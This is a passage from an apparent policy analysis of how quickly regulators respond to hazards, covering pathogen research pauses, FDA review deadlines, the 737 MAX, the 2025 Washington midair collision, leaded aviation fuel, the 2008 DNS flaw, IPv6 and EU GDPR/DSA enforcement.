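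The number of agencies involved depends on the product. Corn that makes its own insecticide concerns all three, because it is a crop, a pesticide and a food. Some other products have been covered by none of them. The Department of Agriculture relied on a law against plant pests, which applied to most early engineered crops only because their developers had used genetic material from such pests. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass whose developer had used no such material. The grass might have spread its resistance to wild relatives just as easily whether or not it contained pest material.

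A product can also cause trouble after each agency has done its own job. In 1998 EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink corn for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out allergic reactions. The approval depended on farmers and grain handlers keeping StarLink apart from other corn, but in 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. Federal investigators later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the corn was responsible.

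Approval was sometimes slow even when only one agency was responsible. The FDA alone handled the approval of a fast-growing, genetically engineered salmon, which took from 1995 to 2015. It used a law written for animal medicines, which was a poor fit for a fish. How well an existing law suits a new product may matter as much as how many agencies apply it.

### Pausing high-risk pathogen research

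The US government still controls gain-of-function research mainly through conditions on funding. This research makes a pathogen more harmful or more easily transmitted, usually to learn how to prevent or treat disease. The United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. A separate federal programme controls who may hold and use certain dangerous agents, but private research is otherwise mostly outside federal policy.

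On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for some studies of influenza and of the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It expected expert advice to take six months and the new policy another three, with everything finished within a year (U.S. government, 2014). The pause lasted 38 months, until NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). A new framework then required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to review risky proposals before funding them. HHS lists only three projects as having gone through that review, and two of them had already passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause. The small number could mean that few scientists wanted to do this research or that the framework's definition of it was too narrow to cover much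 of it.

A broader policy followed in May 2024. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave institutions a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, after universities had spent that year preparing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to revise or replace the policy, which never properly took effect.

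The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and NIH refused new applications for it from 7 May. The replacement policy took much longer. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave OSTP 120 days, but OSTP published the policy on 20 July 2026, after 441 days.

Both pauses began almost immediately, but each time the government took more than three times as long as planned to decide which research to allow. An official can stop a whole category of research without judging any particular experiment, but restarting it requires defining which experiments are too dangerous, and scientists disagree about that. The government also faced no penalty for being late, while the researchers had to wait.

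The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A borderline project goes through several reviews:

1. The lead researcher judges whether the work could qualify as dangerous and certifies the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits, followed by a full assessment and safety plan if an agency is considering funding the project.
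3. A single review body for the whole government studies the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in an emergency or for national security.
4. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

A single review body should prevent agencies from applying different standards to similar experiments. But the system depends heavily on researchers first judging whether their own work is dangerous. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declare harmless, and a researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cautious researchers may therefore send many harmless projects for review, which would make the 90-day target harder to meet.

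The definition leaves a lot open to interpretation. It replaces a list-based approach with seven possible outcomes and a test of whether the work could have serious consequences for society. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supports tighter control, thinks agencies could apply it anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. The American Society for Microbiology objects that broad bans will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and told CIDRAP that better facilities and training would be wiser (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A broad definition lets agencies deal with techniques that nobody has thought of yet, but until agencies explain how they will use it, scientists cannot tell which projects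 are safe to propose.

The policy sets conflicting deadlines for agencies to issue guidance: 120 days in one place (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). Projects that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Any further delay would therefore hold up useful projects as well as dangerous ones.

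The gap from 1976 also remains. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must now report risky work funded from other sources, but the policy only encourages laboratories with no federal money to follow similar procedures. Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need a new statute. Work done purely on computers is also mostly exempt, although OSTP will convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

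### Drug approval and the effects of deadlines

Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was too weak and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States.

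In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill before the thalidomide disaster, so this is another case of a focusing event helping a stalled proposal.

Reviews then became so slow that patients as well as companies complained. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by set dates. The 1997 renewal shortened the target for standard drugs to 10 months and kept the 6-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics worried that an agency dependent on companies' fees would be vulnerable to capture.

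KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The average could exceed the target because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back for more evidence. The FDA also gained staff at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the deadlines.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and the medical researchers Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the side effects of review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They used approval times for drugs with new active ingredients reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once the deadlines existed, approvals clustered just before them. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that this might have unintended consequences for safety. In the original results, drugs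 approved in the last two months before a deadline had more than five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so that estimate was very imprecise.

The FDA disputed the finding and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but replied that the FDA's own records also contained errors and that the conclusions still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, such as those that require a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. That is about 13 drugs, so few that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%.

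Even a clear difference would not prove that the deadlines made reviewers careless. Suppose reviews without a deadline would take 4 to 16 months, spread evenly, with harder cases taking longer. A 10-month deadline would not affect reviews of the easier half, but reviews of the harder half would finish just before the deadline. Drugs approved at the deadline would have more safety problems than the others even if reviewers made no extra mistakes. The table compares that deadline with hiring enough staff to shorten every review by 15%.

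| | Easiest case | Average | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 10-month deadline | 4 months | 8.5 months | 10 months |
| More staff, no deadline | 3.4 months | 8.5 months | 13.6 months |

Both reforms save the same time on average, but the deadline cuts time only from the difficult cases. This fits the argument by Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would be just as efficient without the added risk. The example probably exaggerates the harm, because a deadline may also cut the time a file sits idle.

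A fairer test would compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved just after one, since the late ones were presumably at least as hard to judge. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into the last stages of deliberation. This makes it more likely that deadlines do some harm, though how much is still uncertain.

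Any rule that sets a deadline for a regulator's decision must therefore specify what happens when time runs out. Automatic approval, as in 1938, puts the public at risk whenever the agency is short of staff. Automatic refusal is safer, but it can block useful products and makes it easy for an agency to stop a product it dislikes. Missing the FDA's current targets triggers neither, because no law forces the agency to decide on time. Reviewers can take longer over a worrying drug, although missed targets may weaken the agency's case when Congress next renews the fees.

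The right choice also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. If the FDA approves a drug too hastily, it can add a warning or withdraw the drug, though some patients will already have suffered. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory may be impossible to contain, so a reviewer with serious doubts about an experiment should be able to pause the deadline. The same question arises with shorter reviews, such as the US government's review of new AI models before release, which can last up to 30 days. If a regulator publishes how its decisions turned out and how close each came to the deadline, outsiders can check whether the time limit is too short.

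## Does aviation regulation respond as quickly to pollution as to crashes?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, deals with both sudden disasters and slow pollution. Airliner crashes are rare but can kill hundreds of people at once. Many small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel, which exposes people living near airports to low doses of lead. A crash is an imperfect stand-in for a frontier risk because it is much smaller than the worst reactor accident or an escaped pathogen. But the same agency has a role in both crashes and pollution, which makes them easier to compare.

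### Certificates, orders and investigations

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified its design. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect an aircraft, repair it, or change how it is flown. In an emergency, the FAA can do this within days, without first seeking public comment, and can ground a whole fleet.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can only recommend changes, and the FAA can refuse them. Keeping the two jobs apart makes sense because an investigator that also wrote the rules would sometimes have to decide whether its own rules had caused a crash.

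Both agencies can also learn from near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers report close calls through several programmes, some of which protect them from punishment, and radar and cockpit warning systems record others automatically. The agencies should therefore be able to spot a danger before it kills anyone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was pointing too steeply upward. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly.

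On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued an airworthiness directive on 7 November and completed a formal risk analysis on 3 December. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019)). It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

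That decision is easier to defend than it looks, because the forecast of 15 crashes implied a much smaller danger in the short term. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is about one every three years, so if the risk were spread evenly, the chance of a crash in any 97 days would be about 9%. Fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were flying at the time, which lowers the chance to around 1%. An official who trusted the estimate could have thought it reasonable to wait a few months for the new software.

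An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the FAA finished its analysis, and killed 157 people. The 1% estimate was probably far too low, although events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* reports that an FAA representative had defended the agency by saying that such analyses often overstate the danger, and that neither the FAA nor Boeing had made the estimate public. An expert panel later recommended 13 improvements to the method, although the FAA would not discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel (The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*).

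China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, 135 days after the Lion Air crash. It told Fox Business that its team had worked overnight on satellite data from the accident (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had a common cause, while other regulators acted because the crashes looked similar.

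Each foreign regulator controls its own airspace and could close it to the MAX without anyone's permission. As in the example of five agencies, the first response was very quick because any one of them could act alone. They had been much less useful as a safeguard in 2017, when they relied heavily on the FAA's certification and so missed the same flaw the FAA did. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned the software and the FAA required new pilot training.

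### Letting the manufacturer check its own work

The FAA may authorise a manufacturer's employees to confirm on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet the rules, so it does not inspect every part of a design itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and managed these employees under FAA supervision.

Delegation can save a lot of time. Boeing's engineers already understand the design, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to repeat all their work. Checks can also go ahead without waiting for a free official. Such waits are a problem for the NRC when several reactor applications arrive at once.

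But an employee who finds a fault may have to delay a product that the employer is racing to sell. JURIST reports that the congressional inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX listed "conflicted representation" among five main causes, along with production pressures and a culture of concealment. The inquiry also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the report's criticism of Boeing's engineering assumptions fits what crash investigators found.

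The FAA can reduce the conflict by delegating routine checks and checking the new and dangerous parts itself, but it depends on the manufacturer to tell it which parts those are. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. These measures deal with pressure on individual employees, but they help less if the FAA lacks the expertise to question what a company tells it.

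The MAX may also be a counterexample to the claim that delegation is faster. The fleet was grounded for 20 months, which may have been longer than the time delegation saved.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

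The helicopter was following an official route that passed close to the approach to a runway. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, in 944,179 commercial flights. This broad count included aircraft up to a nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically. But in 85 cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

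Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, explained to Congress why these encounters prompted so little action. An FAA computer system flagged 874 possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as near collisions. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Two pilots can follow every rule and still come dangerously close, particularly if the rules allow a helicopter to fly near a runway.

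The other organisations knew even less. The Army did not take part in the main programme for sharing safety data. The airline took part but could not see the FAA's radar-based measurements. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off a collision warning in another aircraft. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

False alarms made real danger harder to notice. Researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of controllers' collision alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the accident, such alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions.

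After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. Their managers did not adopt the idea, and the controllers recalled getting little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because its chart standards reserved "hotspots" for ground traffic.

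The FAA moved quickly once people had died. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB called the arrangement an "intolerable risk" and urged the FAA to keep helicopters away when certain runways were in use (NTSB, 2025). Three days later, the FAA permanently closed the stretch of route beside the airport (FAA, 2025). The closure came 44 days after the collision and about 12 years after the near miss that had prompted the controllers' proposal. "The data was there," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy admitted (WTOP, *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route along Potomac*, 2025).

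The FAA may have been slow to act partly because it runs air traffic control as well as regulating it. Closing the route would have inconvenienced helicopter operators every day, and controllers were already under pressure to keep traffic moving. An internal FAA office has overseen the air traffic service since 2004, but Homendy reports that some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The old Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors.

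The NTSB's independence allowed it to name the FAA's failures as a cause of the accident, but it had much less influence beforehand. It had asked the FAA to require more passenger flights to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. The request concerned smaller operators, so accepting it might not have prevented the collision two months later. But the NTSB found in a simulation that similar equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received.

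### Leaded aviation fuel

Lead in fuel prevents knocking, a damaging form of combustion, in powerful piston engines. Jets do not need it, but about 175,000 active aircraft in the United States have piston engines, and most of their fuel contains lead. These aircraft produced 70% of the country's lead emissions to air in 2017, according to *Aircraft Endangerment Finding NACAA Briefing* (Clarke, 2023). Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, says more than five million people, including 360,000 children under five, live near the airports these aircraft use.

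The harm to any one child is small and hard to trace. *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), by the environmental law group Earthjustice, cites a study in which children living within 500 metres of an airport had 4.4% more lead in their blood than other children. But families near airports may differ from other families in ways that affect their exposure to lead. This is less of a problem for a Michigan study, which found that blood lead near airports fell in the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when there were fewer flights.

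Another study that Earthjustice cites estimated that lead from aircraft lowers children's IQ enough to reduce their earnings by a total of $1.06 billion a year, in 2006 dollars. The Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $6 million in 2008, which makes that loss equivalent to roughly 177 deaths a year. The FAA's estimate for an unrepaired MAX implies about 59 deaths a year, if each of the 15.4 crashes killed as many people as the average of the two that happened. Lost earnings and lost lives are not really interchangeable, and the MAX estimate was probably too low. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that regulators moved slowly on lead because the harm was trivial.

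Friends of the Earth petitioned EPA in October 2006 to find that lead from aircraft endangers public health. EPA dates its reply to July 2012, after the group had sued. Further petitions followed in 2014 and 2021, and EPA did not agree to prepare a finding until January 2022. It published a draft that October and received more than 53,000 comments, just over 600 of them unique letters, according to EPA's *Finding That Lead Emissions From Aircraft Engines That Operate on Leaded Fuel* (2023). EPA issued the final finding in October 2023, 17 years after the first petition.

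The endangerment finding required EPA to set emission standards and the FAA to set a fuel standard, but it restricted nothing by itself (EPA, 2023). The FAA (2023) promised to begin rulemaking, and one of its officials expected the process to take about two years (FLYING, *EPA Releases Endangerment Finding on 100LL*). By March 2026, neither agency had proposed a standard, as Earthjustice complained.

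The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (July 2026) schedules the start of the fuel rule for its second phase, after tests of three candidate fuels. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that the tests should finish in spring 2027 and the second phase in mid-to-late 2028. The FAA would therefore begin the rule at least three years after promising it.

In a 2024 law, Congress set a goal of ending the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* that the FAA's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive. The law also prevents most airports from banning leaded fuel before then unless a suitable replacement is on sale. California's own ban starts in January 2031.

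EPA's lead finding could also be vulnerable to challenge. In February 2026 EPA repealed its finding on greenhouse gases from vehicles, using a narrower reading of words such as "cause" and "contribute". National Law Review warns that the same reading could undermine EPA's finding on greenhouse gases from aircraft. The lead finding rests on the same section of the Clean Air Act as the aircraft greenhouse gas finding, so opponents could use the same argument against it.

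### Why the lead took longer

EPA alone was responsible for the 17 years before it found the emissions dangerous. The FAA doesn't have to regulate the fuel until EPA makes that finding, so the agencies work one after the other. This split in authority is an obvious explanation for the slow response, but giving EPA both jobs would not have removed the 17-year delay. EPA might have had more reason to finish the finding, though, if it could also have changed the fuel.

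The lack of a simple substitute for leaded fuel explains more of the delay. The FAA has concluded that no unleaded fuel is similar enough to replace it without other changes. None of the three developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, and some aircraft may need new engine parts. Switching too quickly could cause crashes, which the FAA exists to prevent, if the new fuel damaged engines.

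Earthjustice replies that approved alternatives already exist for nearly all piston aircraft, and that a firm legal deadline would encourage companies to supply them. This is a fair criticism of a plan that leaves the choice of fuel to the market. Airports have little reason to install new tanks until they know which fuel will become standard, and producers have little reason to expand until airports buy. The FAA also acknowledges that lower-octane unleaded fuels already work in most low-performance engines, so regulators could have reduced some of the lead pollution without solving the whole problem.

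Industry also has a much stronger voice than the people breathing the lead. Nine associations, representing groups such as pilots, manufacturers, airports and oil companies, signed a statement in the FAA's plan, but no group representing airport neighbours did. Campaigners have taken up the neighbours' cause, as Wilson's theory of entrepreneurial politics would suggest, but for years they could not make EPA act.

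### Testing the type of harm

If the type of harm alone explained how quickly regulators act, the FAA should have dealt quickly with dangers that could cause a crash, and regulators should have been equally slow to remove lead from cars. The table compares five cases.

| Danger | Early warning or first step | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Grounding, March 2019 | 135 days |
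| Helicopter route near Washington | Near miss, 2013 | Closure, March 2025 | About 12 years |
| Radio calls that block each other | Petition to the FAA, 1984 | No warning system in use by February 2026 | Over 41 years |
| Leaded aviation fuel | Petition to EPA, 2006 | No fuel rule begun by July 2026 | Almost 20 years |
| Leaded fuel for cars | EPA's first limits, 1973 | End of use in most vehicles, 1996 | 23 years |

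Another known danger, blocked radio calls, also contributed to the collision near Washington. When two people transmit on the same frequency, each can block the other. The FAA responded to the 1984 petition with voluntary equipment standards, but only one manufacturer ever won approval for a device to prevent simultaneous calls. Seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a crew member pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds during the transmission, and the crew never heard the instruction.

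Regulators were slow to act on the helicopter route and the radios, even though both could cause a crash. The FAA had sole authority over the route and needed no new technology to close it, yet it acted quickly only after people had died. This fits the evidence that disasters push problems onto the agenda. But regulators did not ground the MAX after its first crash.

Regulators can remove a diffuse harm faster when other conditions are favourable, as they did with lead in car fuel. EPA had the authority both to assess the health risk and to regulate the fuel. Carmakers, a powerful industry, also had a reason to support the change, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. The final ban took 23 years, but EPA had cut the permitted amount of lead by more than 90% by 1986. Efforts to remove lead from aviation fuel had neither advantage, and the planned end date is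 more than 30 years after the one for cars.

Comparing five cases with different starting points cannot show how much each factor contributes. The remedies also differ, because regulators can ground a fleet with one order and reverse it later, while a new fuel needs refineries, tanks and modified engines. However their agencies were organized, regulators could not have replaced leaded aviation fuel in 135 days without grounding much of the small-aircraft fleet.

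The type of harm still matters, because pollution never produces a single event that forces a decision. A crash also automatically brings in the NTSB, whose recommendations the Department of Transportation must by law answer within 90 days. No equivalent body investigates lead around airports, and Friends of the Earth waited almost six years for a reply to its petition. A duty to reply doesn't force a regulator to act, as the FAA's refusal in November 2024 shows, but it does make the regulator explain its delay.

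## How well do decentralised internet institutions handle urgent faults and everyday harms?

The FAA can ground a fleet of aircraft with one order, but nobody can order the whole internet to change. The engineers who write its technical standards cannot enforce them, and each government can enforce rules on only part of the network.

### Who runs what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the standards that let computers from different makers exchange data. Companies adopt them voluntarily, and the IETF says it has no power to control or patrol the internet. According to Mark Nottingham, an internet engineer, its members routinely tell newcomers who expect enforcement that "there are no standards police." But a company often has little choice about following a standard once all its customers and partners use it.

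The IETF makes decisions by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a working group must consider and answer every technical objection but need not satisfy every objector. If an engineer objects that a proposed design is clumsier than an alternative, the group can answer that it already has working code for the proposed design and that the alternative is riskier. The chair can then go ahead with the proposed design. But if five people have found a real problem that nobody has answered, the group may not have rough consensus, even with a hundred supporters.

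This rule avoids the worst delays of requiring everyone to agree, because one stubborn person cannot block a standard, but the process is still slow. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020, as standards became more complex and more dependent on one another. Huitema, in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, found a similar average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group.

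The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses so that two websites cannot claim the same one. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate website content outside a narrow technical remit. This leaves fraud, invasions of privacy and dangerous products mainly to governments.

### The secret repair of 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a serious flaw in the domain name system, which turns a name such as google.com into the numerical address that computers use. An internet provider's server looks up the address and stores it for a while. Attackers had long known they could try to send the server a forged answer before the real one arrived, but they had to guess an identification number with about 65,000 possible values. They got few chances because the server usually relied on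 its stored answer.

Kaminsky found a way to get almost unlimited chances. As MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) explains, an attacker could make the server look up a series of invented names, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server had no stored answers for these names, so it had to ask again each time. Test attacks took as little as ten seconds. A criminal could have used the method to send a bank's customers to a fake website or to intercept email.

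Sixteen experts, some from rival companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and Sun, met at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington, on 31 March. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet we have a problem*, many had flown in without knowing why. They chose a stopgap that made each server send its requests through a random port, a kind of numbered channel. Attackers would then have to guess the port as well as the identification number, which cut each guess's chance of success from 1 in 65,536 to about 1 in a billion.

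*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) describes how CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, then contacted about 150 suppliers. The suppliers released their patches together on 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting. If one company had released its patch early, attackers could have studied it, worked out the flaw and attacked other suppliers' customers.

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to discuss the details for 30 days, but the details leaked after 13. Attack software appeared two days later, and CERT confirmed the first successful attacks on 30 July. By then many people had installed the patch. The share of home users' systems at risk had fallen from 70% to 47% in the first weekend. In a group of servers that Faber tracked, the share at risk fell from 62% to about 25% in a month.

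Secrecy helped, but it could not have lasted much longer. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that another researcher independently found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. The lack of detail also slowed the repair, because some administrators doubted the danger was real and hesitated to change a vital system without knowing why.

The suppliers cooperated because all their customers were in danger, the patch was fairly easy to make, and they were few enough to coordinate privately. But they were lucky that Kaminsky wanted to fix the flaw and knew whom to call, since no organisation was formally responsible for it. No one could compel the owners of unpatched servers to act, either. An agency with a duty to receive such reports and legal power over the slowest operators could have made the repair less dependent on luck.

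### The long move to IPv6

Every device that connects directly to the internet needs a numerical address. The older addressing system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so in the 1990s the IETF designed a replacement, IPv6, with vastly more. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first reached 50% only in spring 2026. APNIC, which manages addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, has a lower estimate of worldwide adoption, 42%, because it gives more weight to countries with many internet users. SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well* puts adoption at 52% in North America, 28% in greater Europe and 4% in Africa.

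IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 must usually keep supporting IPv4 until almost everyone else has moved. Suppose IPv4 costs an operator €1 million a year to run and IPv6 would cost €300,000. An operator that moves early pays €1.3 million a year to run both. Each operator therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even though each would save €700,000 a year if they all moved and dropped IPv4.

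Operators can also delay moving to IPv6 by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. New companies have less reason to wait. India's Reliance Jio, for example, had no large IPv4 network to protect and built its mobile service around IPv6. APNIC argues that slow adoption does not mean IPv6 has failed, because established operators had good reasons to keep using equipment they had already bought. Those reasons are a fair defence of the operators, but they also make voluntary coordination slow.

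The 2008 patch was different because it immediately protected anyone who installed it, even if nobody else did. One proposed long-term repair for the domain name system was to have servers sign their answers cryptographically, but a signature helps only if the receiving server checks it. Even a dangerous flaw could take years to fix if the remedy depended on others adopting it too.

Everyday harms are even harder to solve voluntarily. Network operators can expect to benefit from IPv6 eventually, but a platform that rejects fraudulent advertisements loses revenue while its users get most of the benefit.

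### Two European designs for everyday harms

The European Union has used two different enforcement systems for diffuse harms online. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, limits how organisations use personal data. If a company operates in several EU countries, the data protection authority in the country of its main EU base leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If any of them objects and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

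This system is less decentralised than it looks, because many large technology companies have their EU base in Ireland. Cnam's *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework* lists Ireland as the base for services including Google Search, Apple's App Store and Microsoft's Bing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore leads many of the most important cases.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks to users. The European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervises services with at least 45 million users in the EU, while national regulators supervise most smaller ones. The largest services must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create. The Commission's AI Office also has powers over some AI systems in very large platforms. Before making a final decision, the Commission consults a board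 of national regulators but does not need their agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

By early December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen DSA proceedings and issued 20 preliminary findings, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The table compares those three cases with four large GDPR cases that Ireland led.

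| Company and subject | Regulator | Case opened | Decision | Time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information | Ireland | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 months | €225 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | Ireland | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 months | €1.2 billion |
| Instagram, children's data | Ireland | September 2020 | September 2022 | 24 months | €405 million |
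| TikTok, data transfers to China | Ireland | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 months | €530 million |
| X, deceptive design and transparency | Commission | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | €120 million |
| AliExpress, illegal products | Commission | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |
| Temu, illegal products | Commission | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million |

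### Is the central model faster?

The Commission's three cases took about two years on average, compared with nearly three for the four Irish ones. But the DSA is so new that only its quicker cases have had time to finish. The Commission opened its first proceedings in December 2023, so a case as long as TikTok's 44 months could not yet appear in the table. Its investigation of Meta over addictive design and the protection of children began on 16 May 2024, and datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* shows that the first preliminary findings came only in April 2026. The case was still open in December 2026, after 30 months, already longer than any of the three that ended in fines.

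Comparing the two laws at the same age removes some of this bias. The DSA began applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, and by December 2026, about 39 months later, the Commission's fines under it totalled €870 million. When the GDPR was about the same age, national authorities leading cross-border cases had fined Amazon €746 million and WhatsApp €225 million, a total of €971 million before counting some smaller penalties. Fines are only a rough measure of enforcement, but these totals give little support to the idea that the central model produced results much faster.

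The Commission also has an easier caseload in one respect. It had designated only 23 platforms and two search engines by September 2024 (Cullen International, 2024), whereas data protection authorities deal with organisations of every size. But the DSA requires the Commission to judge whether a company has properly assessed risks such as addictive design, and it has few precedents for doing so.

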